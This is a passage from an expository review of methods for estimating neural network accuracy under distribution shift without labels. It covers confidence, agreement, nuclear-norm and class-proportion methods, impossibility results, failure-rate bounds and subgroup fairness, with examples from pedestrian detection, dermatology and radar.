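Real results show the same difference. MOVAL's sensitivity estimates for the classification tasks were off by 15.8 points on average, five times as much as its accuracy estimates. Li and colleagues also tested it on three tasks in which a network outlines an organ or a lesion in a magnetic resonance (MRI) scan, and sensitivity is the share of the true area that the network marks. The average errors in estimated sensitivity, in percentage points, were:

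| Task | Artificial changes | Real new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, 10 classes | 9.5 | – |
| Everyday photographs, 100 classes | 15.1 | – |
| Skin lesions | – | 23.0 |
| Heart scans | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Prostate scans | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Stroke lesions in brain scans | 2.8 | 29.3 |

Sensitivity was predictable to within a few percentage points for hearts and prostates, probably because every scan contains the organ and its shape varies little. For skin lesions, the figure is an average over the lesion types. A clinic could know a classifier's overall accuracy to within about four percentage points and still not know whether it finds 80% or 57% of lesions of a given type.

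The stroke results also show that artificial tests can understate error. The error was about 3 points on scans altered by computer, but ten times as large on scans from 12 other scanners. Li and colleagues report 6,572 test settings, which come from 449 changes to the data. They counted each change once for each of five metrics, and counted many again with other training methods or less labelled data. Only 28 of the 449 changes were real moves to another scanner, hospital or image collection. Li and colleagues also chose a different combination of estimates for each task and metric, so a developer with a new task may not do as well.

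Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in how images are taken, and they advise users to make sure that new patients come from similar regions and demographic groups. This limits its use for assessing fairness, because a hospital that wants to know whether a classifier will work on patients unlike those in the test would be using MOVAL outside these conditions.

A classifier gives an answer for every image, but a pedestrian detector gives confidence scores only for the people it finds. Averaging those scores can indicate how many of its detections are correct, but not how many people it missed. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Performance of Deep Neural Networks Using Model Conformance* (2023) predicted performance on unlabelled driving data, both for traffic signs and for a collection of camera and laser-scanner recordings used in object detection.

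### Agreement between networks

Another approach is to train two networks separately and compare their answers on the new images. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, so frequent disagreement suggests a high error rate. But Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, point out that networks with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes. If two networks are each wrong on 20% of images and give the same wrong answer on 15%, they disagree on at most 10%.

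When researchers plot many networks' accuracy in a new domain against their accuracy on the original test set, the points often form a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when they do, the agreement between pairs of networks also forms a line, with largely the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can find the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy, rather than treating disagreement as the error rate.

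For example, suppose that one pair of networks agrees on 90% of the test images and 76% of the new ones, and another pair on 80% and 62%. The line through these points is

new = 1.4 × old − 50.

A network with a test accuracy of 85% should then have 1.4 × 85 − 50 = 69% accuracy in the new domain. In practice, researchers first rescale the percentages so that the points fit a line better. A developer can check whether the agreement points form a line before relying on the result. The pattern held across a wide range of networks and datasets, but the paper does not claim it is universal.

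The second opinion can also come from a foundation model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the foundation model's predictions with those of the network under test, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It then estimates performance from how closely the network's predictions match the combined ones. A model trained on different data is less likely to share the network's mistakes. The paper reports consistent improvements over earlier methods.

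### How predictions spread over the classes

After a data shift, a network may assign nearly every image to the same class with high confidence. The spread of its predictions across classes reveals this problem, but its average confidence does not. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 scores that measure confidence, spread or both.

The most successful was the nuclear norm. It starts from a table P with a row for each of the M new images and a column for each of the k classes, filled with the network's probabilities. The score is

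(sum of the singular values of P) ÷ √(min(M, k) × M),

where the singular values measure how far the rows extend in independent directions. The score is high when the network is confident about individual images and uses all the classes. For four images and two classes:

| Network's answers | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain, two images in each class | 100% | 1.00 |
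| Certain, all four in one class | 100% | 0.71 |
| 50% for each class on every image | 50% | 0.50 |

To convert the score into an accuracy estimate, a developer makes many altered copies of the labelled test set, for instance with added blur or noise, measures the score and the accuracy on each copy, and fits a line through the results.

Deng and colleagues measured how well such lines fit using R², which is 1 when the score determines accuracy exactly. Across four collections of altered photographs, the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for thresholded confidence and 0.86 for average confidence. Part of the difference came from networks whose confidence predicted accuracy poorly. On one set of blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images, thresholded confidence had an R² of at least 0.95 for four of the five networks but only 0.41 for the fifth, ConvNeXt, for which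 the nuclear norm had 0.97. Thresholded confidence did slightly better than the nuclear norm, with an R² of 0.985 compared with 0.975, when the alterations imitated three-dimensional effects such as fog that thickens with distance.

The same scores can help a developer choose between networks. Deng and colleagues ranked 45 tumour-detection networks on tissue slides from outside the training domain. A perfect ranking would have a rank correlation of 1 with true accuracy. The correlation was 0.77 for the nuclear norm and 0.11 for thresholded confidence.

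The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one, but average confidence and difference of confidences still tracked accuracy well. A network gets a low score for spread even when it is right to put almost every image in one class. This makes the nuclear norm a doubtful choice for skin cancer screening, because the rarest type of lesion in the HAM10000 dataset is less than 2% as common as ordinary moles.

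Other researchers train a predictor on examples of past shifts. In *Learning to Evaluate* (2026), each example contains a description of how a dataset differs from a model's training data, along with the model's true accuracy on that dataset. The trained predictor then estimates the accuracy of a new model on unlabelled data. The choice of description matters because a small change in the inputs can harm accuracy more than a large one. On ten collections of tabular data, *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022) found that predictors based on measures of shift did not generalize to unseen domains, while predictors that modelled the errors themselves did better.

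### Using known class proportions

A developer who knows how common each class will be can check the network's answers against those proportions. If half of all inputs belong to a class but the network assigns only 5% of all inputs to it, at least 45% of the network's answers must be wrong.

Zang and colleagues used this idea for sea radar, where a network classifies each echo as coming from a target, such as a ship or buoy, or from the waves. Their method assigns a label to each new echo so that the labels have the same proportions as in the training data and fit the network's probabilities as closely as possible. The predicted error rate is the average, over all the new echoes, of 1 minus the network's probability for the assigned label.

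Suppose a network gives each of four echoes a 95% probability of being waves. Average confidence predicts an error rate of 5%. If half of the training echoes came from targets, the new method assigns two of the four to waves, with an error of 0.05 each, and two to targets, with an error of 0.95 each. These errors average to a predicted error rate of 50%.

The data were 71 hourly recordings from the coast of Yantai in China, in seas that ranged from fairly calm to rough. Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and estimated the error rate of each on the other 70. To stop the many easy recordings from dominating the results, they grouped the recordings by true error rate and gave each group equal weight. The average errors of the estimates, in percentage points, were:

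| Method | Target or waves | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Importance weighting | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 31.5 | 35.1 |
| Thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Class proportions | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Class proportions with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The last method measures the share of assignments whose cost exceeds a threshold set on labelled data, so a few extreme costs have less effect. The confidence methods performed worst where the detectors failed most, because the detectors still assigned high confidence to their wrong answers.

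This large advantage depends on the class proportions staying the same, which Zang and colleagues assume. If a perfect and fully confident classifier moved from HAM10000 (11% melanoma) to SIIM-ISIC (under 2%), its predicted error rate would be about 9%, because the method would wrongly relabel that share of lesions as melanoma. In the radar study, a sudden absence of ships would have a similar effect.

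### What each method needs

The choice of method also depends on what the developer or hospital has access to:

| Method | From labelled data | From the network |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding map | A stored tree with its boxes and failure rates | Embeddings |
| Importance weighting | The test inputs and their outcomes, kept until use | Nothing more |
| Average confidence | Nothing | Probabilities |
| Thresholded confidence, MOVAL | A stored threshold or set of corrections | Probabilities |
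| Agreement | The test inputs and the network's accuracy on them | Answers from several networks |
| Nuclear norm | A line fitted on altered copies of the test set | Probabilities |
| Class proportions | The proportions, and a threshold in one version | Probabilities |

Privacy rules may prevent a developer from sending patients' test images to another hospital, which makes importance weighting harder to use there than a stored threshold. Li and colleagues found that MOVAL gave stable results with only about 60 labelled images per class. A hospital that buys a closed product may see only its final answers, without probabilities or embeddings. It could still compare those answers with another network's, or use importance weighting if the seller supplied the test data.

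All of these methods also need a representative batch of inputs from the new domain. The context method can use public records instead, but embedding maps and confidence scores require someone to photograph the new city first.

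## How far a prediction can be trusted

Every performance prediction reuses something measured in the old test. The context method reuses the miss rate within each context. O'Brien and colleagues explicitly assume that the network's expected performance within each context stays the same even if the mix of contexts changes.

The prediction of 17% for the invented city took the detector's miss rates, 5% by day and 25% at night, from its old test. Suppose that many of the city's roads have no street lights, so the detector misses 40% of people there at night. The true miss rate is then

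0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 40% = 2% + 24% = 26%.

The developer knew exactly how common day and night would be and made no arithmetic mistakes, but the prediction is nine points too low.

Other methods fail in the same way when something else changes:

| Method | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Context method | The error rate within each context |
| Embedding map | The share of each outcome within each leaf |
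| Importance weighting | The correct answer for a given input |
| Average confidence | How often answers with a given score are correct |
| Thresholded confidence | The score that the right share of images exceeds |
| Agreement | The match between the lines for agreement and accuracy |
| Class proportions | How common each class is |

Developers often adopt these assumptions because they are assumptions that have worked before. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the correct confidence threshold may be different in a new domain, but they reuse the old one because it gave accurate estimates in their experiments.

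### Conditions that nobody recorded

The night miss rate can rise even if the detector performs exactly as before on every kind of street. Suppose that at night it misses 20% of people on lit streets and 45% on unlit ones. In the test, a fifth of the people it met at night were on unlit streets, and in the new city four fifths are:

test: 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 45% = 25%

new city: 0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 45% = 40%.

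A developer who had recorded street lighting would have predicted 26% with the same formula. The assumption therefore holds only if the recorded contexts capture every change that affects the detector.

O'Brien derived the formula assuming that the recorded variables determine the outcome. Photographs do not meet this assumption, and O'Brien left them to future work.

A developer who cannot measure the new night miss rate can still calculate the highest acceptable rate. If the overall limit is 20%, the night rate must stay below (20% − 2%) ÷ 0.60 = 30%. That allows a rise of only five points, but the context method's predictions were off by about ten points when O'Brien and colleagues applied it to datasets from other cameras.

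### Why unlabelled images cannot settle the question

Photographs from the new domain would show that its streets are darker, but they may still be compatible with very different error rates. Suppose that a skin-lesion classifier flags every suspicious-looking lesion and clears every ordinary-looking one. Its test gave these results:

| | Suspicious | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 90 | 10 | 100 |
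| Benign | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The classifier wrongly flagged 90 lesions and missed 10 melanomas, an error rate of 10%. A new clinic then sent 1,000 photographs without diagnoses. Half showed suspicious lesions, compared with 18% in the test.

One explanation is label shift, in which melanoma is more common at this clinic but melanomas and benign lesions each look the same as before. If 90% of melanomas and 10% of benign lesions look suspicious, half of all lesions will look suspicious only if half are melanomas. Out of 1,000 lesions, the classifier then misses 50 of the 500 melanomas and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 benign lesions, so its error rate is still 10%.

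Another explanation is covariate shift, in which the clinic sees more suspicious-looking lesions, but a lesion of a given appearance is as likely to be melanoma as before. Half of the 500 suspicious lesions are then benign, and about 6 of the 500 ordinary ones are melanomas, so the classifier gets about 256 of the 1,000 lesions wrong, or 25.6%.

The photographs and the network's answers, confidence scores and embeddings are identical in the two cases, so a method that uses only these and the old test results will give the same estimate in both. Even an estimate halfway between the two rates, 17.8%, would be off by 7.8 points whichever explanation was true.

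Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to illustrate a general proof. They show that nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in a new domain unless the available data and assumptions fix p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, in that domain. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier. Without assumptions, the same photographs are compatible with any error rate from 0 to 100%, since the network's answers could all be right or all be wrong.

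*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines programs trained on labelled examples from one domain and unlabelled examples from another. It proves that two tasks can look the same in the available data even though weighting the labelled examples to resemble the unlabelled ones greatly improves learning in one task and badly harms it in the other.

If the developer could justify either label shift or covariate shift as the explanation for the clinic's photographs, there would again be a single performance prediction. Label shift may fit a specialist clinic that receives patients with probable melanoma, while a publicity campaign that brings in people with odd-looking moles may be closer to covariate shift. To choose between them, the developer needs evidence from outside the photographs, such as referral records or diagnoses of a sample of the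 lesions.

The impossibility proof matters less for pedestrian detection, because the photograph itself usually shows the correct answer. But covariate shift also requires that every kind of input in the new domain appeared in the old one. No two street photographs are identical, so the developer has to assume that some old images are similar enough to the new ones. For the related problem of training a classifier, Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions.

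Monitoring the network after release does not remove this limit. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers while keeping the inputs the same. None of its label-free warning measures changed.

Changes in the inputs are easier to detect, but guarantees of detection can apply to only a narrow range of cases. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built an alarm for networks that classify rows of tabular data. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to change its original answers on new data while still classifying labelled old examples correctly. The alarm goes off if these two goals conflict less than they do on familiar data. It matched or outperformed earlier methods on harmful shifts. The researchers also proved that the alarm's signal works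 for sufficiently extreme shifts, but none of the ten benchmarks they checked met the proof's condition.

### When the cause of a change is unknown

An experiment from October 2026 shows how much the choice of assumption can matter. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues estimated the performance of a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will stop subscribing. They created two situations in which the recorded data showed less listening.

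In one, they increased the share of users who really listened less. In the other, they simulated a failure in the data pipeline, the software that prepares the model's inputs, by setting the recorded listening of half the users to zero, although those users were as active as before and no more likely to leave.

Importance weighting suits a real change in behaviour because it counts the old records of inactive users more heavily. It makes the same adjustment after the pipeline failure, even though many of the new zeros belong to active users. Optimal transport instead pairs new records with labelled old ones and keeps the old labels, which assumes that the recorded features have changed but the outcomes have not. This suits the pipeline failure but not a real change in behaviour.

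The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, in points out of 100, along with the error from assuming that performance had not changed:

| What changed | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| The pipeline failed | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method was accurate in the situation it suited, but in the other it was worse than making no adjustment. When both changes happened together, reusing the old test score was better than either method.

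Camera images can be ambiguous in the same way. If images from a fleet of cars become darker, the cars may be driving more at night, or a software update may have darkened their daytime images. If the update is the cause, a developer who assumed more night driving would apply the night miss rate to people the cars encountered during the day.

Leest and colleagues propose using the pipeline's records to find out what failed. Engineers then reproduce the fault in the old labelled data and weight that data using only features the fault did not affect. In a wider set of tests on the streaming data, with values missing from the inputs, this combination had an average F1 error of 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for weighting alone and 11.2 for assuming no change. On loan data with the same kind of fault, assuming no change did best.

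These tests assumed that engineers had identified every fault they needed to reproduce. In a separate 12-week demonstration, the combined method missed a sharp fall in performance in week eight, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause.

### How much a finite test can show

Even if every assumption holds, a finite test leaves some uncertainty. In the invented test set, the detector missed 40 of 800 people by day and 50 of 200 at night. If those encounters were independent, its overall miss rate of 9% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. The predicted miss rate of 17% for the city with more people at night has a margin of about 3.7 points, because it depends more on the 200 nighttime encounters.

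That gives a range of roughly 13% to 21%, which excludes the true rate of 26% on the unlit roads. A test ten times as large would narrow the range but keep it centred on 17%. Error bars of this kind account for chance in the test, but not for the possibility that the miss rates no longer apply.

For systems that must almost never fail, engineers often start from a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

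q ≈ −ln 0.05 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

A run of 3,000 successes supports a claim that the failure rate is at most about one in 1,000. Engineers have used this reasoning for the protection systems that shut down nuclear reactors when something goes wrong. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) report that the computer-based system at Britain's Sizewell B power station went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of one failure in 1,000.

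The calculation assumes that each kind of emergency is as common in the test as in real operation. Bishop and Povyakalo show what can still be claimed when the proportions differ. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of emergency, with only six tests (0.2%) for one of the kinds. If real use has the same mix, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If that rare kind makes up 10.2% of real use, and the most common kind becomes correspondingly less common, the bound rises to 4%.

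The six tests cause the increase. Six successes can rule out only failure rates above 39% for that kind of emergency, and 10.2% × 39% = 4%. For a quick and slightly more cautious bound, an engineer can use

bound = 3 × the largest value of (share in use ÷ number of tests),

taken over all the kinds. Here it gives 3 × 0.102 ÷ 6 = 5.1%. Another 300 tests of the rare kind would bring the exact bound down from 4% to 0.22%, and 300 extra tests of every kind would restore the original 0.1%.

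Applied to contexts, this bound would prevent a single success in fog from counting as a miss rate of zero, because it allows for the worst distribution of failures that the test results do not rule out. But it still assumes that each kind of emergency has the same failure rate in use as in the test, so it would not account for the unlit roads.

A network that sometimes fails in testing needs more trials. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the permitted rate p₀. To estimate the rate to within p₀ ÷ 2 with 95% confidence, its formula requires about

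n = 1.96² × (p₀ ÷ 2) ÷ (p₀ ÷ 2)² ≈ 7.7 ÷ p₀

randomly chosen test cases. For a limit of 10⁻⁵, that is 770,000 cases, with about four failures expected among them. The formula is only approximate with so few failures.

All these calculations count independent trials, so developers must also decide what a trial is. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) suggests that for an automated vehicle it could be a whole trip. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats each decision by a monitor to let the car proceed or to intervene as a trial. It notes that these decisions are at best approximately independent, because one often affects the next.

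Salako and Muhammad also examine records that show how often such a monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or failed to intervene. They find that an assessor who tries to allow for the missing detail with pessimistic assumptions can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, so cautious assumptions alone don't make a prediction safe to use.

### Predictions compared with a safety limit

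The context method's predictions for people in the road were mostly off by two to five percentage points. The illustrative safety limit derived earlier was one miss in 100,000 critical encounters, or 0.001%. An error of two points is 2,000 times that limit.

That comparison is too simple because the predictions are for single images and the limit is for whole encounters. In the stopped-car case that Salay and colleagues studied, a collision required 14 misses. If frames were independent, missing the car in 6.7% of them gave about a 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ chance of a collision.

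The same formula shows how an error in the predicted miss rate would affect the result:

| True miss rate per frame | Error in a prediction of 6.7% | Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 0 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7.1% | 0.4 points | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8.7% | 2 points | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 11.7% | 5 points | 3.7 × 10⁻³ |

If the true miss rate is 0.4 percentage points higher than predicted, the chance of a dangerous encounter nearly doubles. If it is two points higher, the chance is 17 times as high, and if it is five points higher, about 320 times. Clustered misses would raise all these figures.

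Current methods therefore cannot show that a detector meets a limit of 10⁻⁵. They are better suited to finding domains where the detector is clearly inadequate. If a developer requires a miss rate of no more than 10% in single images, a prediction of 17% is a good reason to delay release, even if it could be off by five points. If it could be off by ten points, as for the datasets from other cameras, the prediction would not show whether the detector meets even the 10% limit.

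### Predictions for subgroups

A fairness requirement may need a separate prediction for each subgroup, and predictions for small groups have wide margins of error. If a detector misses 10% of 1,000 adults and 20% of 50 children in a test, the measured gap is 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The result is therefore compatible with no gap. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the small number of children, so testing more adults would hardly reduce it.

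Errors in the two predictions may also cancel or add up. If a new camera raises the detector's miss rate by five percentage points for both adults and children, both predictions are wrong but the predicted gap is right. If it raises the miss rate only for children, perhaps because they are smaller in the image, the predicted gap is five points too small.

Cautious assumptions about each group can create a false gap. The context method counts untested contexts as certain misses, and a small group will usually have more of them. Suppose that the detector really misses 10% of adults and 10% of children, but that 5% of the encounters with children are in contexts that the test did not include for children. The predicted miss rate for children is

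0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100% = 14.5%,

compared with 10% for adults. This may be a sensible warning about safety, but it is not evidence that the detector treats children worse. It could also lead a developer to reject a fair detector in favour of one that only had more complete tests.

Confidence scores can hide a real gap between groups of people, just as they can between classes. Li and colleagues point out that a single correction for all classes can even widen the discrepancy between common and rare ones. Suppose that a network is right about 90% of 900 patients with lighter skin and 70% of 100 patients with darker skin, and that its average confidence is 88% for both. Its overall accuracy is

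0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%,

so the scores appear to need no correction. An estimate from average confidence would show no gap, although the true gap is 20 points.

Correcting the scores separately for each group, as MOVAL does for each class, would solve this problem in the test set. But it requires group labels, which most public collections of skin images lack and a new clinic's photographs may lack too.

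Some methods search without group labels for subgroups on which a network performs poorly. O'Brien and colleagues describe one of these, GEORGE, by Sohoni and colleagues, which groups images with similar embeddings and trains the network to perform well on every group. But images could have similar embeddings because of the lighting or the camera, so these groups may not match the ones that a fairness requirement protects.

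SUDO (Kiyasseh et al., 2024) estimates how reliable a medical network's answers are on images from a new domain, without needing diagnoses for those images. It takes new images that the network scored similarly, temporarily labels them all malignant, and trains a second classifier to tell them apart from known benign images. It then repeats the process with the new images labelled benign and compared with known malignant ones. The label whose classifier performs better on old, correctly labelled images is more likely to be right for most of the new ones.

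Kiyasseh and colleagues looked for bias by running this comparison separately for different groups of patients, which still requires knowing each new patient's group. SUDO uses old labelled images to determine which temporary label is better, so the impossibility result also applies to it, and it can be wrong if the relation between appearance and diagnosis has changed.

Labels from the new domain are the only remedy that does not depend on such assumptions, and each group needs its own labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that give a list of possible answers for each image. Within every class, the list must include the correct answer at least a set share of the time, such as 90%. In the experiments, lists that met the target on average sometimes fell far short of it for particular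 classes.

They prove that no method without labels from the new domain can always meet such a target without making some lists longer than necessary. Their solution is to label a sample from each class. For seven types of skin lesion, a target of 90% and 95% confidence that every type meets it, their formula requires at least

ln(0.05 ÷ 14) ÷ ln 0.9 = 53.5,

or 54 labelled lesions of each type. With fewer, the method has to include that type in every list. The same arithmetic applies to groups defined by skin tone. If a type makes up only 1% of lesions, a clinic that picks lesions at random would have to diagnose about 5,400 to find 54 of them.

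## Whether safety and fairness depend on prediction

Diagnosing 5,400 lesions before a clinic can trust a classifier is slow and expensive, which is the main practical reason for wanting predictions that need no labels. O'Brien and colleagues make a stronger claim, that developers cannot meet safety and fairness requirements without prediction. Their argument needs four premises:

1. A safety or fairness requirement concerns the network's performance where people use it.
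2. Results from the old test do not settle what that performance will be.
3. Measuring performance in the new domain before release is too slow, costly or dangerous.
4. Predictions are accurate enough to base a decision on.

The first two premises are enough to support the weak conclusion that every decision to release a network depends on some forecast. A developer who relies on the old test score is forecasting that nothing important will change. Even a developer who measured the miss rate in the new city last week is assuming that next week will be similar.

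The strong conclusion, that developers need methods that predict performance without any labels, requires all four premises. O'Brien writes in the thesis that whether a network performs well enough for a new domain "can only be answered by predicting", which is true if any forecast counts as a prediction. In their 2022 paper, O'Brien and colleagues adopt the strong conclusion when they call techniques that work without labelled data essential.

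### Whether the network's average error rate matters

Safety is a property of the whole system, so a network's error rate sometimes has little effect on it. Suppose a warehouse cart has a laser scanner that reliably stops it before it touches anything, and uses a neural network only to plan its route from camera images. If the network misses a person, the cart stops abruptly and loses time, but nobody is hurt. To show that the cart is safe, the developer needs good evidence about the scanner and hardly any about the network.

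Few systems on public roads have a safeguard that good. In the car example, the limit on missed pedestrians depended on other safeguards catching 99.9% of misses. That figure could also change in a new city, so the developer has to forecast the performance of both the safeguards and the network. The same applies to the cap that nearly eliminated the robot arm's collisions, because O'Brien chose it from test results and tried it only under the original conditions.

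An average can also be the wrong quantity to predict. If a regulator required a miss rate of at most 10% in every kind of light, the hypothetical detector, which misses 25% of people at night, would fail in every city, and the developer would not need to know how common night driving was there. But a detector that met this requirement in the old test could still fail it on darker streets, so the developer would have to assume that its miss rate in each kind of light would stay the same.

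Worst cases are also harder to estimate than averages. The pedestrian test by O'Brien and colleagues averaged 16 people for each context in the road. If a detector missed two of 16, its true miss rate in that context could be from about 2% to 38%.

### Whether the old test is enough

Testing a network in every condition it will meet would help, but it would not remove the need for prediction, because the overall result would still depend on how often each condition occurred in the test. Reweighting the results for a new city is a prediction, and using them unchanged assumes that the conditions occur there in the same proportions as in the test.

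Experience with skin cancer networks supports the premise that test results are not enough. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a meta-analysis published in August 2026, found a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 85%, as good as specialists or better in direct comparisons. It also describes a study at 29 German centres in which AI assistance helped doctors recognise melanoma in patients, but less than in earlier studies that used stored images. How doctors work in a busy clinic could partly explain the difference. The meta-analysis also cites more direct evidence from Thomas and colleagues, who found that performance was worse after release than in the tests done beforehand.

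Better training does not remove the problem either. O'Brien points out that generalisation researchers usually aim for a higher average score on a fixed dataset, which does not show where the network has improved or for whom.

### Measuring performance before release

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a carmaker must know whether a detector is safe in a given operating domain, but cannot practically test it in every possible one. However, the carmaker only has to test the detector in the domains it plans to enter, and it can often do so without putting anyone at risk.

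The developer can also narrow the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is allowed to operate. If the hypothetical detector were allowed to operate only by day, its expected miss rate in the new city would be 5% instead of 17%. The car would have to do without it for the 60% of encounters that happen at night, and the developer would need some way to stop drivers from using it then. The 5% figure also assumes that the old daytime miss rate still holds in the new city.

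Another option is to run the network silently, recording its answers without acting on them. A human drives the car while its cameras record, and people later mark every pedestrian in a sample of the images. In a clinic, doctors diagnose patients as usual without seeing the network's answers, and their diagnoses serve as labels. A clinic that diagnoses 20 lesions a day would have 400 labelled cases after 20 working days. Silent running exposes nobody to the network's errors, but it cannot show how doctors or drivers will behave once they rely on the network. It also cannot reveal a melanoma that both the doctor and the network overlook.

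A staged release tests the whole system, including the people who use it. A carmaker might begin with ten cars and trained safety drivers, then add more cars if the results are good. But the first people to encounter those cars bear some of the risk, and a small fleet can reveal only fairly common failures. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes less than one severe collision in ten million hours, a developer needs about 30 million hours of driving without one. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years.

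### What 400 labels can show

For less strict limits, a small labelled sample is often enough. Suppose that people label 400 randomly chosen, independent encounters with pedestrians in the new city, and the detector has missed 17% of them. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 400) = 0.037,

or about 3.7 percentage points. The context method's predictions were mostly off by 0.5 to 5 points within one collection and by about 10 on datasets from other cameras. A sample of 400 is therefore about as accurate as the published predictions at their best, and considerably better than they were after a change of camera.

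The sample also reflects conditions that nobody recorded. In the version of the city with many unlit roads, the true miss rate was 26% and the context method predicted 17%. A sample of 400 would probably give an estimate between 22% and 30%.

Methods that predict performance from confidence scores or embeddings need images from the new domain, so a developer who uses them needs only labels to measure performance directly. Most people can mark the pedestrians in a street photograph, but labeling a skin lesion may require a biopsy. The case for prediction without labels is therefore stronger in medicine than in driving.

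Even where labels are cheap, a sample of 400 may contain too few of the people or cases that matter most. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, a sample of 400 pedestrians includes about 40 children. If the miss rate among those children is 20%, its margin of error is 12 percentage points, and the developer would need about 4,000 pedestrians to get 400 children. A sample of 400 lesions would include about seven melanomas at the rate in SIIM-ISIC, far too few to estimate sensitivity. The developer would need nearly 23,000 diagnosed lesions to get 400 melanomas.

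Methods that work without labels can help decide which images to label. Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, trained a network to recognise aircraft in about 22,000 images from Southern California, then tested it on about 10,000 from Northern California. Its accuracy on the northern images was 93%, below the 97% an operator might require. A random tenth of those images gave a similar figure, 92%, so a developer could have discovered the shortfall with far fewer labels.

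Cody and colleagues then looked for northern images with combinations of properties, such as brightness and colour, that were missing from the southern ones. Adding 157 of these to the training images raised accuracy to 97%, compared with 95% when they added the same number at random. The two scores are not quite comparable, because they tested each network only on the northern images they had not added to its training set. Removing 157 unusual images from the test could by itself have raised the score by up to 1.5 points, which is most of the difference between the two methods.

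### How accurate a prediction has to be

Predictions can fail with no sign of it in the unlabelled data, and their errors are often far larger than a strict safety limit. But a prediction only has to be accurate enough to show whether the network exceeds the limit. If the limit is a 10% error rate and predictions could be off by five points, a prediction of 17% is good enough to act on, but with a prediction of 8% the true rate could be on either side of the limit.

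The strong conclusion is false as a general rule because its premises about measurement and accuracy are hard to satisfy together. Measurement is most difficult when the limit is very strict, such as one collision in ten million hours, but current predictions are much too imprecise for such limits. When the limit is loose enough for a prediction to be useful, a few hundred labels will often show more reliably whether the network meets it.

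Predictions are most useful where labels are unavailable or would take too long to collect. To measure a system's miss rate on 400 encounters in each of 50 cities, a carmaker would need 20,000 labelled encounters. It could instead predict the miss rate in all 50 from weather records and traffic counts, then collect labels only in the most promising few. Prediction is not strictly essential, because the carmaker could wait and measure every city, but if the system would save lives, the delay would mean more deaths.

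If a prediction is too pessimistic, the developer delays a good system or collects labels it did not need, but if it is too optimistic, people may be injured. A developer can therefore reasonably use a prediction to stop a release on weaker evidence than it would need to approve one.

O'Brien and colleagues also propose that their embedding map can help to decide whether a network has been tested enough for a new domain. They would use the share of new images that fall outside the tested boxes, where the network's outcome is unknown. This share is hard to interpret, because counting unknown outcomes as successes gave the better prediction for pedestrian images but the worse one for animal images. A large share is a good reason to label some of those images, but it doesn't show how the network performs on them.

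### Rejecting doubtful inputs

In selective classification, a network classifies an image only when its confidence score is high, and a person handles the rest. A developer could use this method instead of predicting how often the network will fail. It appears to make the network safe to use anywhere, since unfamiliar images should get low confidence scores.

It works only if the network is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose that a diagnostic network serves two groups of patients and rejects every case below a certain confidence:

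| Group | Correct before | Rejected | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 810 of 900 (90%) | 160 | 720 of 740 (97%) |
| Smaller group | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50 | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Everyone | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 210 | 740 of 790 (94%) |

Overall accuracy rises by seven points, but accuracy for the smaller group falls by 20 points because the network makes most of its errors on that group with high confidence. The network also rejects half of the smaller group but only 18% of the larger one.

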